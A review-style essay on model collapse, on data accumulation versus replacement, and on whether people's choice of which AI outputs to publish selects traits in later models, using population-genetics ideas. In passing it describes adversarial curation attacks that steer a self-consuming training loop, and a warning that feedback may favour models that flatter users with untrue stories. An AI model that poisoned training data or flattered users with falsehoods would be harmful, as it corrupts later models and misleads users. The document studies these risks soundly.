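# Human choice of AI outputs as selection on later models

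## Training models on the output of earlier models

People who use generative AI to make text, images, sound or video commonly ask for several versions and publish one online. The companies that build these systems collect much of their training data from the web, so some of what people chose to publish ends up in the training data of later models, a cycle we call the publication loop. Human choice may act on models through this loop much as selection acts on a living population, making preferred outputs more common from one model to the next. Whether it does depends first on what happens to a model when its training data contain the output of earlier models. Computer scientists began to study this question seriously around 2023, and many of their early conclusions were pessimistic.

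### Models as probability distributions

A generative model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over possible outputs. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The system produces an output by drawing from the distribution, so the same request can lead to different answers. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make a set of example outputs more probable.

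Suppose a model can only name a pet, and gives "dog" with probability 0.70, "cat" with 0.25 and "tortoise" with 0.05. These three numbers are its model distribution, p_t, where t counts generations. A generation is one round of producing outputs, choosing among them and training the next model on data that includes the chosen ones, although the simplest experiments skip the choosing. If a thousand pet owners supplied the answers used to train the first model, those answers are reference data, which comes from outside the loop and is usually made by people. Answers drawn from the model are synthetic data.

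Two measures help in following such a model over time. Diversity, D, is the probability that two randomly drawn outputs are of different kinds, or 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. For the pet model it is 1 − (0.49 + 0.0625 + 0.0025), or about 0.45. If the next model gives the three animals 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01, D falls to 0.38. The second measure, KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), tells how far one distribution lies from another:

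KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. Between the first pet model and the second, it is about 0.04. The tortoise term adds 0.08, which the other two terms partly cancel, so a rare output can dominate the measure. If the second model gave "tortoise" a probability of exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite. Maximum likelihood, the usual training method, amounts to finding the model with the smallest KL divergence from the frequencies in the training data.

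### How rare outputs disappear

If the next pet model learns only from 20 outputs of the first, the chance that none of them is "tortoise" is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. In that case, a model that fits its data perfectly gives "tortoise" zero probability, and the word cannot appear in any later sample unless somebody adds reference data. A larger sample makes this loss less likely (0.6% with 100 outputs), but many things in language are far rarer than one in twenty. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the general argument that an output with a probability below 1/M appears, on average, less than once in a sample of M.

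The shares of the surviving outputs also change at random, because 20 draws seldom match the model's proportions exactly. Population geneticists call this drift. If a model reproduces its M training examples exactly, two draws from it will hit the same example with probability 1/M, and then they must agree. Otherwise they behave like two independent draws from the previous model. So D is multiplied by 1 − 1/M per generation, on average. With 20 examples it halves in about 14 generations. With a million it would take nearly 700,000, which suggests that finite sampling alone could remove a large model's rare outputs long before it greatly reduced the model's overall variety. Eventually, though, only one output remains, and the chance that it is a given output equals that output's initial share (0.70 for "dog").

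Real models add other errors to this sampling error. One comes from limited expressiveness, such as fitting a single bell curve to data that form two separate clusters. Another comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data. These errors can give probability to outputs that no person would have produced, and the next model then learns from those too. Shumailov and colleagues named this process model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses information about the rare outputs in the tails of the original distribution. In the late stage, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. Shumailov and colleagues proved that when a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve, in any number of dimensions) is repeatedly refitted to a sample of fixed size, its variance goes to zero with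 probability one, while its expected distance from the true distribution grows without limit. The proofs assume that each training set comes entirely from the newest model. The original article misstated this condition, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected it in *Author Correction*.

### The experiment of 2024

The same article contains the experiment that made model collapse widely known. It used OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters that was small even when Meta released it in 2022. Shumailov and colleagues first fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then split that text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced a synthetic dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation on this dataset and repeated the process up to generation 9, with five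 runs from different random seeds.

They scored each generation by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were picking among 34 equally likely tokens at every step. The untuned model scored 115, and fine-tuning on the real text lowered this to 34. In one set of runs, later generations trained on no original text, and perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In the other, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the degradation was minor. The comparison is imperfect because the runs with original data trained for ten passes and the others for five.

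Average scores don't show all of the damage. Given a passage about the builders of English church towers, the first model continued with text about Revival architecture that was not very accurate. By generation 5 the continuation had become a list of languages, and by generation 9 a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repetition was the cause, but when they penalised it, perplexity doubled. Over the generations, the output narrowed towards text that the first model would have rated as very probable, while errors accumulated in a growing tail of text that it would hardly ever have produced.

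The paper is best read as history. It showed that model collapse can occur in a language model and that keeping a modest amount of human text in the training data weakens it considerably. It could not show what would happen to large models trained on the changing web, and those models have since improved greatly while synthetic text spread. Yarin Gal, a co-author, told Communications of the ACM that collapse deserved companies' attention but was not the imminent disaster described in some news coverage.

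### Replacing data or adding to them

Most early studies discarded the old data at every generation, but on the web new pages mostly add to the old ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and sampled a new dataset of equal size from each model. They trained the next model either on the new dataset alone ("replace") or on all the data so far ("accumulate"). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the reference data came from outside the loop but not from people.

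For a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters, the test loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was 1.82 at the first generation. By the fourth, it had risen to 2.39 under replacement and fallen to 1.74 under accumulation. After ten generations of replacement, it was 2.91. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which a purely synthetic dataset grew at the same pace. The loss still rose, to 2.18, so dataset size alone does not explain the difference.

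They also explained this for linear regression, where exact formulas are available. Under replacement, the fresh noise from each generation carries over in full to every later model, so the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under accumulation, the data of generation i make up only 1/i of the pool when they enter it, so their noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

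| Next training set | Regression error after n generations (first generation = 1) | After 10 generations | GPT-2 loss at generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, fixed size | n | 10 | 2.39 |
| Replace, growing size | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 2.93 | 2.18 |
| Accumulate | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.55 | 1.74 |

The method of generating text also matters. At a low temperature, a setting that favours the most probable tokens, the loss under replacement reached 9.85 by generation 10. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, and this probably made their models narrow faster than plain sampling would have.

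With accumulation, the error in a model of human faces still rose, though much more slowly. The generated faces kept major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories became scarce. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that contained them, so it had kept the ability but rarely used it. This kind of loss is easy to miss in an average error score.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, compared replacing earlier data with accumulating it in three settings that had been used to argue for collapse, including the fine-tuning of Google's Gemma 2 language models with up to 27 billion parameters. Replacement led to collapse in all three settings, and accumulation avoided it. For a one-dimensional Gaussian, they calculated that about 84% of the variance survives endless accumulation with 10 samples per generation, and 98% with 100. To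 address the objection that no company can train on an ever-growing pool, they also trained each model on a fixed-size random sample of the pool. The loss rose further than under full accumulation but usually levelled off.

Their last experiment tested how useful synthetic data is in itself. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic ones improved Gemma 2. With more than that, synthetic data nearly always made it worse, and a purely real dataset could beat a mixed one that held ten times as many real examples. A model can therefore stay far from collapse and still be worse than it would have been on human data alone.

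### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed the contrast and looked for its limits. For linear regression, *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the earlier result, which held on average, by showing that the error diverges with probability one under replacement and that accumulation prevents this with probability one. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that accumulation prevents collapse under standard smoothness conditions if each generation is large enough. They also showed that accumulation is not always safe, by constructing artificial families of distributions for which training succeeds on real data but collapses quickly when synthetic data accumulate.

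The web also keeps receiving new human material, and nobody can reliably separate it from the rest. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed this case for Gaussian distributions, with everything pooled and nothing labelled. Let α_t be the synthetic share of the batch added at generation t, n_t the size of the batch and N_{t+1} the size of the pool afterwards. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when

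Σ (1 − α_t) · n_t / N_{t+1} = ∞

Each term is the share of the whole pool that is fresh reference data. With batches of equal size, n_t / N_{t+1} falls roughly as 1/t, and the sum of 1/t is infinite, so any constant share of reference data is enough, however small. A shrinking share is also enough if it falls as slowly as 1/ln t, but not if it falls as 1/√t. With no new reference data, the error stays bounded but does not disappear.

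Convergence in the limit can still be too slow to be useful. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the estimated mean falls as fast as it would on purely real data, apart from a constant factor. Above one half, it falls as N to the power −2(1 − α), where N is the amount of data and α is the synthetic share. Halving the squared error then takes 32 times as much data at a synthetic share of 90%, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With any constant share of real images, the generator stayed better than its first version. At high synthetic shares, however, it eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

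The outcome again depends on what happens to the old data. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), each round combines fresh real samples with output from the current model, and the distribution gradually disperses when the fresh share is 10%. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reports simulations of discrete distributions, like the pet model, in which the share of real data quickly falls toward zero. The final estimate is still better than the first, provided that the number of samples grows fast enough (as the cube of the generation number).

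Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, which seems to contradict Turgeman and Tirer. But the review counts any progressive loss of performance as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues in their theory use the term only for errors that grow without limit. It seems safe to say that runaway failure is unlikely where old data remain and new human data keep arriving, but that a large synthetic share can still make progress require more resources and make rare outputs rarer.

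All these experiments and theorems treat a model's output in much the same way: a computer samples it and adds all of it, or a random part, to the training pool. "Tortoise" enters the next training set about as often as the model produces it, whether or not anyone prefers that output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left filtering by people to future work, and Kazdan and colleagues called their own experiments pessimistic because they "pay no attention to the quality of data". The publication loop differs because people choose what to post. As Gal told Communications of the ACM, they do not post everything their chatbot creates, and they weed out material that is false or makes no sense.

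## The argument that choosing what to publish improves later models

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "butterfly going to the bathroom" to illustrate how a user's small choice, publishing one picture out of four, can affect a training set. Midjourney, a popular image generator, offers four pictures per request, and the user can enlarge any of them. The JourneyDB dataset included only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from the picture the user picked but not from the other three.

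The optimistic argument about the publication loop generalises from cases like this. It has four premises:

1. People publish a non-random part of what models produce.
2. Published outputs enter the training data of later models.
3. Later models come to resemble those outputs.
4. What people publish is better than what they discard.

If all four hold, the argument goes, models improve over the generations instead of collapsing.

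The argument is compatible with the collapse experiments, since Shumailov and colleagues blamed the damage on "indiscriminate" use of model output. But "non-random" in the first premise has to mean that users' choices favour the same property again and again. If half of all users prefer bright pictures and the other half prefer dark ones, the published pictures still have the same mix as the model's output, even though each user chooses carefully.

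### Gwern's essay of 2022

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2022) made an early version of this argument in *Model Collapse Won't Happen*, a page begun the month after OpenAI announced its image generator DALL·E 2 and last revised in May 2026. Critics worried that generated images would pollute the web and spoil the training of later models. Much of Gwern's reply is unrelated to selection, such as the point that existing datasets are already large enough. The part about selection starts from another complaint of the time, that the impressive AI images were cherry-picked. Gwern answers that all images are cherry-picked, and that people typically filter human work much harder than machine work. Gwern also argues that recognising a good sample is easier than making one, so people who filter a model's output contribute something the model lacks, and later models learn more the more heavily people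 filter.

Gwern's later essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025) estimates that picking one output from 1,024 provides under 10 bits of information. A choice among N outputs carries at most log₂ N bits, so picking one butterfly from four adds at most 2 bits. Choosing from a larger set provides more information, but each additional bit requires twice as many outputs. The essay also rates comments that point out a mistake as especially valuable. This makes sense, because a comment that the left hand has six fingers identifies what is wrong with a picture, while a choice among four pictures doesn't show why the other three were rejected.

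This is why Gwern expects even published failures to help. Somebody who posts a deformed hand with the hashtag #dall-e-fail has labelled it as a mistake. Image generators learn from pictures paired with text, so a later model can connect the deformity with the mocking words instead of with hands in general. Suppose 1,000 pictures of hands reach a training set, 100 of them are deformed, and 80 of those carry a mocking caption. Of the 920 others, only 20 are deformed. When asked for an ordinary hand, a model that learned these proportions would produce a deformed one about 2% of the time instead of 10%. In this version of the argument, the number of bad outputs people publish doesn't matter as long as they criticize them and the criticism stays attached to the picture.

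People don't label every failure. Among the unlabeled ones, Gwern distinguishes random errors, which neural networks tolerate well, from systematic ones. A systematic error that critics can notice is regular enough for a model to detect, and the model may learn it as a style. Salvador Dalí's melting watches don't stop anyone from depicting a normal pocket watch, and DALL·E 2's melted hands would likewise become another style users could request. This seems plausible as long as something marks the pictures as DALL·E 2's, such as OpenAI's watermark in the lower right corner. It is less clear what happens when people crop out the watermark and the errors become less distinctive.

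Gwern also remarks in passing that no feasible amount of selection would make the old models produce samples like current ones. Selection can make a model do more often what it already does sometimes, but larger changes have had other causes. Image generators now draw hands much better than in 2022, which is weak evidence for the argument because developers also used larger models and more data over those years and trained models directly on people's ratings.

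### Better images or more publishable images

The post *i doubt model collapse will happen*, three short paragraphs on the discussion forum LessWrong, predicts that people will post mostly the better AI images. As these accumulate online, it argues, diffusion models (the usual kind of image generator, which turns noise into a picture step by step) will become optimised for how often their images get posted, a process it explicitly compares to natural selection. A personal blog post, *Thoughts on Training Data Depletion and Quality Degradation*, applies the same idea to text. It argues that slang and abbreviations have not taken over all of language because formal writing and news reporting keep requiring other styles, and that AI-generated text faces similar pressure from the places where people use it.

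Researchers have also made this argument, usually more briefly. Rylan Schaeffer, who co-authored the two studies that compared replacing data with accumulating them, replied to the 2024 collapse article in *Comments on Shumailov et al*. He argued that the experiments left out realistic conditions, including that "users mainly share higher quality outputs". He gave no evidence for this, and his case rested mainly on the accumulation of data.

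If people consistently publish a certain kind of output, and later models learn from it, then later models will produce more of that kind, whatever it is. This follows from the first three premises alone. It is easily confused with the conclusion that models improve, which also requires the fourth premise.

The LessWrong post concedes that people may also share a lot of flawed AI art, because "anger is much better at getting people to share online than beauty". Models could then end up optimised for pictures that are easy to recognise as AI-made and that infuriate people who dislike AI art. The post concludes only that "AI images are evolving to spread online", which is much weaker than its opening claim that flaws will not get amplified.

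Suppose that one posted image in ten is infuriating, and that people share such images three times as often as the others. The infuriating ones then make up 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%, of all the copies online. A developer who removes duplicates before training would undo most of this effect. Captions might do the same, because the pictures that people share in anger are often the ones that Gwern counts as labelled mistakes. A later model can learn what to avoid if people repost the mockery with the picture, but it learns to make more such pictures if they repost the picture alone, and both outcomes seem plausible.

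The mathematical results are also about preference. Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeated retraining on chosen outputs raises the expected reward, where the reward measures how strongly the choosers prefer an output. In their experiments, the procedure also amplified the biases of whatever did the choosing. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on training AI agents with verified data, describes filtering as moving collapse elsewhere more than eliminating it, since in the long run the training data converge towards what the verifier favours most. It also gives a lower bound on the model's eventual reward. If rewards lie between −C and C, and the verifier's standard is at a KL divergence of ε from the truth, the eventual reward is at least the average reward under the verifier's standard minus C√(2ε). For a careful verifier with ε = 0.02, the deduction is only 0.2C. At ε = 2 it is 2C, the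 entire range of possible rewards, so the bound rules nothing out. People who share whatever makes them angry are presumably applying a standard closer to the second case.

### Is recognising easier than making?

The fourth premise gets most of its support from Gwern's claim that people can recognise good outputs that models cannot reliably make. Computer scientists call the corresponding difference within a language model the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds in *The Future of Facts*. A computational gap exists when checking a solution takes less work than finding one, as with many puzzles. An aesthetic gap exists when somebody can tell that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but cannot write it. A factual gap is the difference between recognising an answer and recalling it.

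They measured the factual gap in models. In one test, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about basketball games from around 2013. When asked for the final score, it was right half of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Used as a filter on 100 of its own answers, it would keep 40 of the 50 correct ones and 6 of the 50 wrong ones, so 87% of what remained would be correct. (This assumes that it judges its own mistakes as well as it judged the false scores that the researchers supplied, which may be too generous.) In general, filtering multiplies the odds that an output is right by

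(share of right outputs kept) / (share of wrong outputs kept)

which is 80/12, or nearly 7, in this case. If a person is to improve the training data in the same way, this ratio has to be well above 1. Whether it is depends a lot on the kind of mistake.

Malformed hands are a favourable case for this argument, because users know what hands look like and can judge them from the picture alone. If a model draws hands correctly in 30% of its pictures, the chance that at least one of four pictures has correct hands is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Users who always chose by the hands would therefore publish correct ones 76% of the time. If a second model trained on the published pictures reproduced this share exactly, its users would have a correct option among four pictures 99.7% of the time. Improvement will be slower in practice, because users also care about faces, colours and jokes, and because most of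 the training data come from other sources. Selection also weakens as the mistakes get smaller, since few users would reject a picture for a slightly wrong thumbnail on a background figure.

A subtle factual error is much harder to catch. A text that puts the Battle of Naseby in 1644 instead of 1645 reads just as well as a correct one, and the evidence against it lies outside the text. Davidson and colleagues note that it is easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". They found that leading models were similarly worse at rejecting a song's false position in a weekly music chart when the song had held that position in a neighbouring week than when it was a random song from the top ten. Errors in fluent AI text tend to resemble "London", because language models are more likely to produce plausible continuations.

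People's judgement seems to have the same weakness. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge the answers of several anonymised language models in three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and as the tasks became denser they relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a model, and another 14% were unsure whether they had ever been affected. Of those who had come across hallucinations, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, which helps only when the false content looks poor.

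Professionals miss such errors too. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied corrections of newspaper articles, which record errors that survived until publication. They then put realistic errors of the same types into texts and asked language models to find them. GPT-5.4 scored only 52% on a measure that combines the share of wrong words it flagged with the share of flagged words that were wrong. Automatic filters would thus have missed many of these errors, at least in mid-2026.

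Suppose that half of a model's drafts contain a subtle error, and that a user publishes 90% of the correct drafts and 80% of the wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is 1.125, and the share of correct texts rises from 50% among the drafts to 53% among the published texts. If the user instead publishes wrong drafts at a higher rate than correct ones, perhaps because an invented detail makes a better story, the ratio falls below 1 and selection makes the training data worse. Recognising can still be easier for some facts. Looking up the date of a battle takes a minute, and a historian may already know it. But the user must first suspect that something is wrong, and many people ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

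*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) supports this emphasis on what the chooser knows with an experiment on handwritten digits. The researchers repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own output, with or without a verifier that filtered the images. When the generator had started from a few thousand real images or fewer, and the verifier had been trained on many more, filtering improved the generator at first and then kept it stable. When the generator had started from all 60,000 real images, filtering no longer improved it but still prevented the severe collapse that occurred without a filter. Avoiding collapse is therefore easier than improving, which requires a verifier with information that the generator lacks. People had such information about hands in 2022, but most people have less information than the model about basketball scores from 2013.

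The benefit can be large when good verification is available. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified part of a synthetic dataset was far more useful than unverified synthetic data, and in some settings more useful than the full human-written dataset. But the verification in those experiments was deliberate, and someone choosing a picture to post is usually not trying to verify anything.

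### Where the objections apply

Most objections to the argument deny only some of its premises. The first premise fails when nobody chooses what to publish, as when a program posts everything it generates. The second fails when published outputs never reach a training set. Gwern's essay itself mentions that Twitter blocked Common Crawl, the web archive on which many datasets are based, so a picture could be very popular on Twitter and still be missing from those datasets. Developers also filter what they collect. Schaeffer counts better filters among the reasons for optimism, and they may well be one, but the developer still makes the final choice.

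The third premise is simplest when there is a single model and its users choose among its outputs. Aaron Snoswell, of the GenAI Lab at Queensland University of Technology, expects people to publish the output of many different systems, and thinks this variety protects against collapse. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) considers a disadvantage of this variety. A model that also learns from what other models' users picked can be pulled away from its own users' preferences. An image generator for architects, for example, might learn from pictures that fans of fantasy art chose to enlarge. It would still come to resemble published outputs, but not the ones its users would have chosen.

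Sabotage, like anger and plausible errors, is an objection to the fourth premise. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines what happens when malicious users, perhaps hired by a competing platform, deliberately choose outputs that ordinary users would not want. Under certain conditions, the loop still converges to what ordinary users prefer. The paper also presents attacks designed to steer the loop away from those preferences.

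Someone can accept all four premises and still worry about diversity. The published butterfly may be the best of the four, and every other published picture may be the best of its batch, while the published pictures as a group become more alike. Gwern's essay ends with a related concern about culture. When excellent work is endless and easy to produce, attention becomes scarce, and a new style may go unnoticed before it has had time to develop.

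## Whether the process counts as evolution

Evolution by natural selection does not require genes. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), some leave more offspring because of these differences (differences in fitness), and offspring resemble their parents (inheritance). Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that the conditions leave open where the variation comes from and who or what does the selecting. A population can therefore meet them whether a dog breeder or a cold winter does the selecting. People's choices among AI outputs might also qualify, depending on what one counts as an individual.

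### Outputs, styles and models

If each output counts as an individual, two of the conditions hold when a user generates four different pictures of the same butterfly and publishes one. Inheritance holds less clearly, because the next model learns from the published picture along with millions of others. Each butterfly it produces resembles all of them a little and has no identifiable parent. Inheritance is clearer where outputs recur exactly, like the word "dog" in the pet model, because one can count copies from one generation to the next.

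Styles and other traits are better candidates. Soft focus, numbered lists and five-fingered hands can each occur in many outputs, and a later model can pick up the trait without reproducing any particular example. Researchers who study cultural evolution already work with units of this kind. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes culture as information that people acquire from others and that can affect their behaviour. Cultural traits vary, pass between people through learning, and become more or less common as people adopt or drop them. The article lists the curation of training data and people's looser interactions with machine output among the ways humans select machine behaviour. It also warns that human feedback may favour machines that please their users, for instance with untrue stories that people find intuitive. This fits the publication loop, but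 the article is conceptual and does not measure any of it. Traits also lack sharp boundaries, so two observers could count them differently.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) instead treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units that evolve. A lineage reproduces when developers fine-tune a model, train another model to imitate it, or build a successor on its design and data. Mutations are changes in architecture or in the mix of training data, and fitness is performance over many tasks, which affects whether developers keep building on the model. These models certainly form a population. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) notes that the public repository Hugging Face passed three million models by 2026, most of them derived from a few large ones.

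Dalla Riva also bred very small language models. Each had a heritable "recipe", the share of its training code that contained brackets, and the models that best distinguished valid code from code with scrambled brackets had the most descendants. Over 25 generations, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89. This shows that selection among whole models works when an experimenter imposes the right conditions. Dalla Riva concedes that the commercial market meets these conditions less well, because the tasks keep changing and a model's success can depend on which rivals exist.

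If models are the individuals, publishing an output changes the data mix of a later model, which Dalla Riva lists as a mutation. Selection happens when users or developers abandon one model for another. Publishing can therefore be both selection among traits and a source of variation among models. Traits are the more useful unit for asking whether people's choices make preferred outputs more common.

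One objection is that training is not reproduction. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, and no parameter setting leaves offspring along the way. Dalla Riva accepts this and compares a training run to the development of a single organism. Reproduction occurs between runs, when one model becomes the basis of another. The reply is simpler for traits, because gradient descent only carries a trait from the published outputs into the next model, much as a child's learning carries a language into the next generation. Researchers can measure what matters here, which is how closely a trait's frequency in the training data predicts its frequency in the new model's output.

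A more serious doubt is how much natural selection explains. Engineers notice failures and design improvements on purpose, and laboratories copy one another. Dalla Riva thinks this is mostly harmless to the theory, because it speeds up the search without changing what counts as success. Boudry and Friederich think it tangles the lines of descent until natural selection "loses traction". Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree, with faithful copying and small, undirected variations at one end and foresighted design at the other. Both views can be right, since selection may help determine where a population of models ends up even if engineers make most of the changes.

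### Drift without preference

Population geneticists describe the kind of drift seen in the pet model with the Wright–Fisher model, which Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright developed around 1930. Each generation of n samples loses 1/n of its diversity on average, so after t generations

D_t = D_0(1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 200 samples per generation, diversity halves in about 138 generations. In *Structural Drift* (2012), James Crutchfield and Sean Whalen studied this kind of drift in chains of learners and compared it to the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line.

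*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) extends the calculation to a body of text that is only partly replaced. If M new words make up a fraction α of the text, the change in a given word's share p has a variance of α²p(1 − p)/M. A batch that makes up a tenth of the text therefore causes a hundredth of the variance it would cause if it were the whole text. This is another reason why keeping old data slows the loss of variety.

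Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, tested how well the Wright–Fisher model describes actual retraining. In a simulation with 1,000 items of knowledge, diversity followed the model's formula to within 0.5%, as expected, because the simulated learner copies frequencies exactly. Trained networks departed from the formula in both directions. Two small networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen. They lost variety more slowly than predicted, but they preserved false variants. An image generator trained on handwritten digits concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster than predicted. It started with thirty kinds of digit (ten digits in three stroke widths) and produced only one kind after fifteen generations.

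Gilestro could reproduce each departure from pure drift by adding a single adjustable bias to the copying step. Pure drift is therefore a useful baseline, but applying it to a particular model requires knowing the direction and size of that model's bias.

### Reference data as immigration

In population genetics, immigrants from a large outside population can restore the variety that drift removes. Gilestro treats reference data in the same way. Let m be the number of real samples added to the n inherited ones at each generation, and let D* be the diversity of the real data. When m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at about

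D = D* · 2m/(2m + 1)

One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity, and ten keep about 95%, regardless of n, the total number of samples per generation. If we trace two outputs of the current model back through the generations, the chance in each generation that they come from the same earlier sample is about 1/n. The chance that one of them comes from a real sample is about 2m/n, where m is the number of real samples per generation. The n cancels, so the probability of reaching a real sample first is 2m/(2m + 1), which is the share of diversity kept. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb, that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from becoming too inbred.

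This is consistent with Turgeman and Tirer's finding that progress becomes very slow when most of each batch is synthetic. They calculated how fast an estimate approaches the truth, while D measures only how varied the outputs are, and a model can produce varied outputs in the wrong proportions.

D also depends mostly on common outputs. An output with frequency p appears at least once among m real samples with probability 1 − e^(−mp), which is only 63% when m = 1/p. To keep something that occurs once in ten thousand real examples, a developer needs at least about ten thousand of them at every generation, and probably more, since a single copy can be lost in the next round of sampling. Choosing examples from the right subject helps. When Gilestro drew a fixed number of real samples from one topic out of ten, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the same number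 covered all topics.

The trained networks benefited more gradually from real data than the simulation did. The digit generator kept all thirty kinds when about 10% of its training data were real, while the simulation needed about 5% real data to keep 95% of its diversity. Gilestro attributes the difference to the generator's bias towards common outputs.

### When selection outweighs drift

Suppose now that people publish one kind of output slightly more often than the alternatives. Call its advantage s, so that s = 0.05 means 5% more copies per generation. The classical rule is that selection prevails when n·s is well above 1 and drift prevails when it is well below 1. A formula published by the geneticist Motoo Kimura in 1962 gives the chance that a variant with share p eventually replaces all others. For organisms with one copy of each gene, it is

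(1 − e^(−2nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2ns))

An output that makes up 10% of a training set of 200 samples (n = 200) has a 10% chance of eventually taking over if it has no advantage. An advantage of 0.1% raises the chance only to 12%, so people's preference hardly matters, but an advantage of 5% raises it to 86%. If n is a million, even an advantage of 0.1% makes takeover practically certain. The training sets of large models contain far more than a million samples, so very weak preferences could shape them, provided that people keep the same preference for many generations.

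A rare output can still be lost even if people prefer it. One that starts as a single sample among 200, with an advantage of 5%, has less than a 10% chance of taking over, and increasing the number of samples does not improve this. Reference data that lacks the preferred trait also works against selection, as immigration does in a population. If such data makes up a tenth of each training set, a rare trait spreads only if its advantage exceeds 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

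The rule assumes that choosers apply some standard of their own. Riis studies models that predict each word from the few words before it but look further ahead when they write. When these models simply published what they wrote, with no such standard applied, the shared text gradually lost every pattern longer than their short memory, and looking ahead no longer made a difference. When publication rewarded qualities that short-memory text could not have, longer patterns survived. Riis acknowledges that modern language models are much more complex, but the same distinction probably applies to them, so a user who always picks the most typical answer would do little to preserve anything unusual.

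### Imperfect inheritance

Selection changes the next generation only to the extent that offspring inherit what the chooser selected. Animal breeders express this in the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the difference between the average of the selected parents and the average of the whole population. R is the resulting change in the average of the next generation. The heritability, h², is the fraction of S that carries over to the next generation.

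Suppose the brightness of a model's pictures follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If users always publish the brightest of four pictures, the published pictures average about 60.3, so the selection differential (S) is 10.3. If the next model's pictures average 52.1, the response to selection (R) is 2.1 and the heritability (h² = R/S) is about 0.2.

In cattle, heritability is below 1 because food and luck also affect how much milk a cow gives, and her calves inherit neither. A model learns from the published picture itself, so it can inherit even a lucky result. Its heritability is still low, because other training data dilutes the published pictures. If published pictures make up a fifth of the relevant training data and the rest keeps the old average, a model that copies its data faithfully moves a fifth of the way from that average towards the published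 pictures.

In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied the breeder's equation to image generation. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures for six rounds, restarting from the original model each time. The result depended mainly on a setting that controls how strictly the pictures follow the prompt. High values, which many users choose for attractive pictures, led to saturated colours and exaggerated fine detail, while low values led to blurred pictures.

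Yoon and colleagues described the high setting as breeding from the 5% of pictures with the most fine detail, and the low setting as breeding from the bottom 30%. With these percentages, the equation closely matched the measured detail. They presumably picked the percentages to fit the data, so the equation described the data more than it predicted them. Still, it fit a trend that arose without anyone choosing pictures, so a steady trend in the output of later models is not enough to show that people wanted it.

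### What learners add

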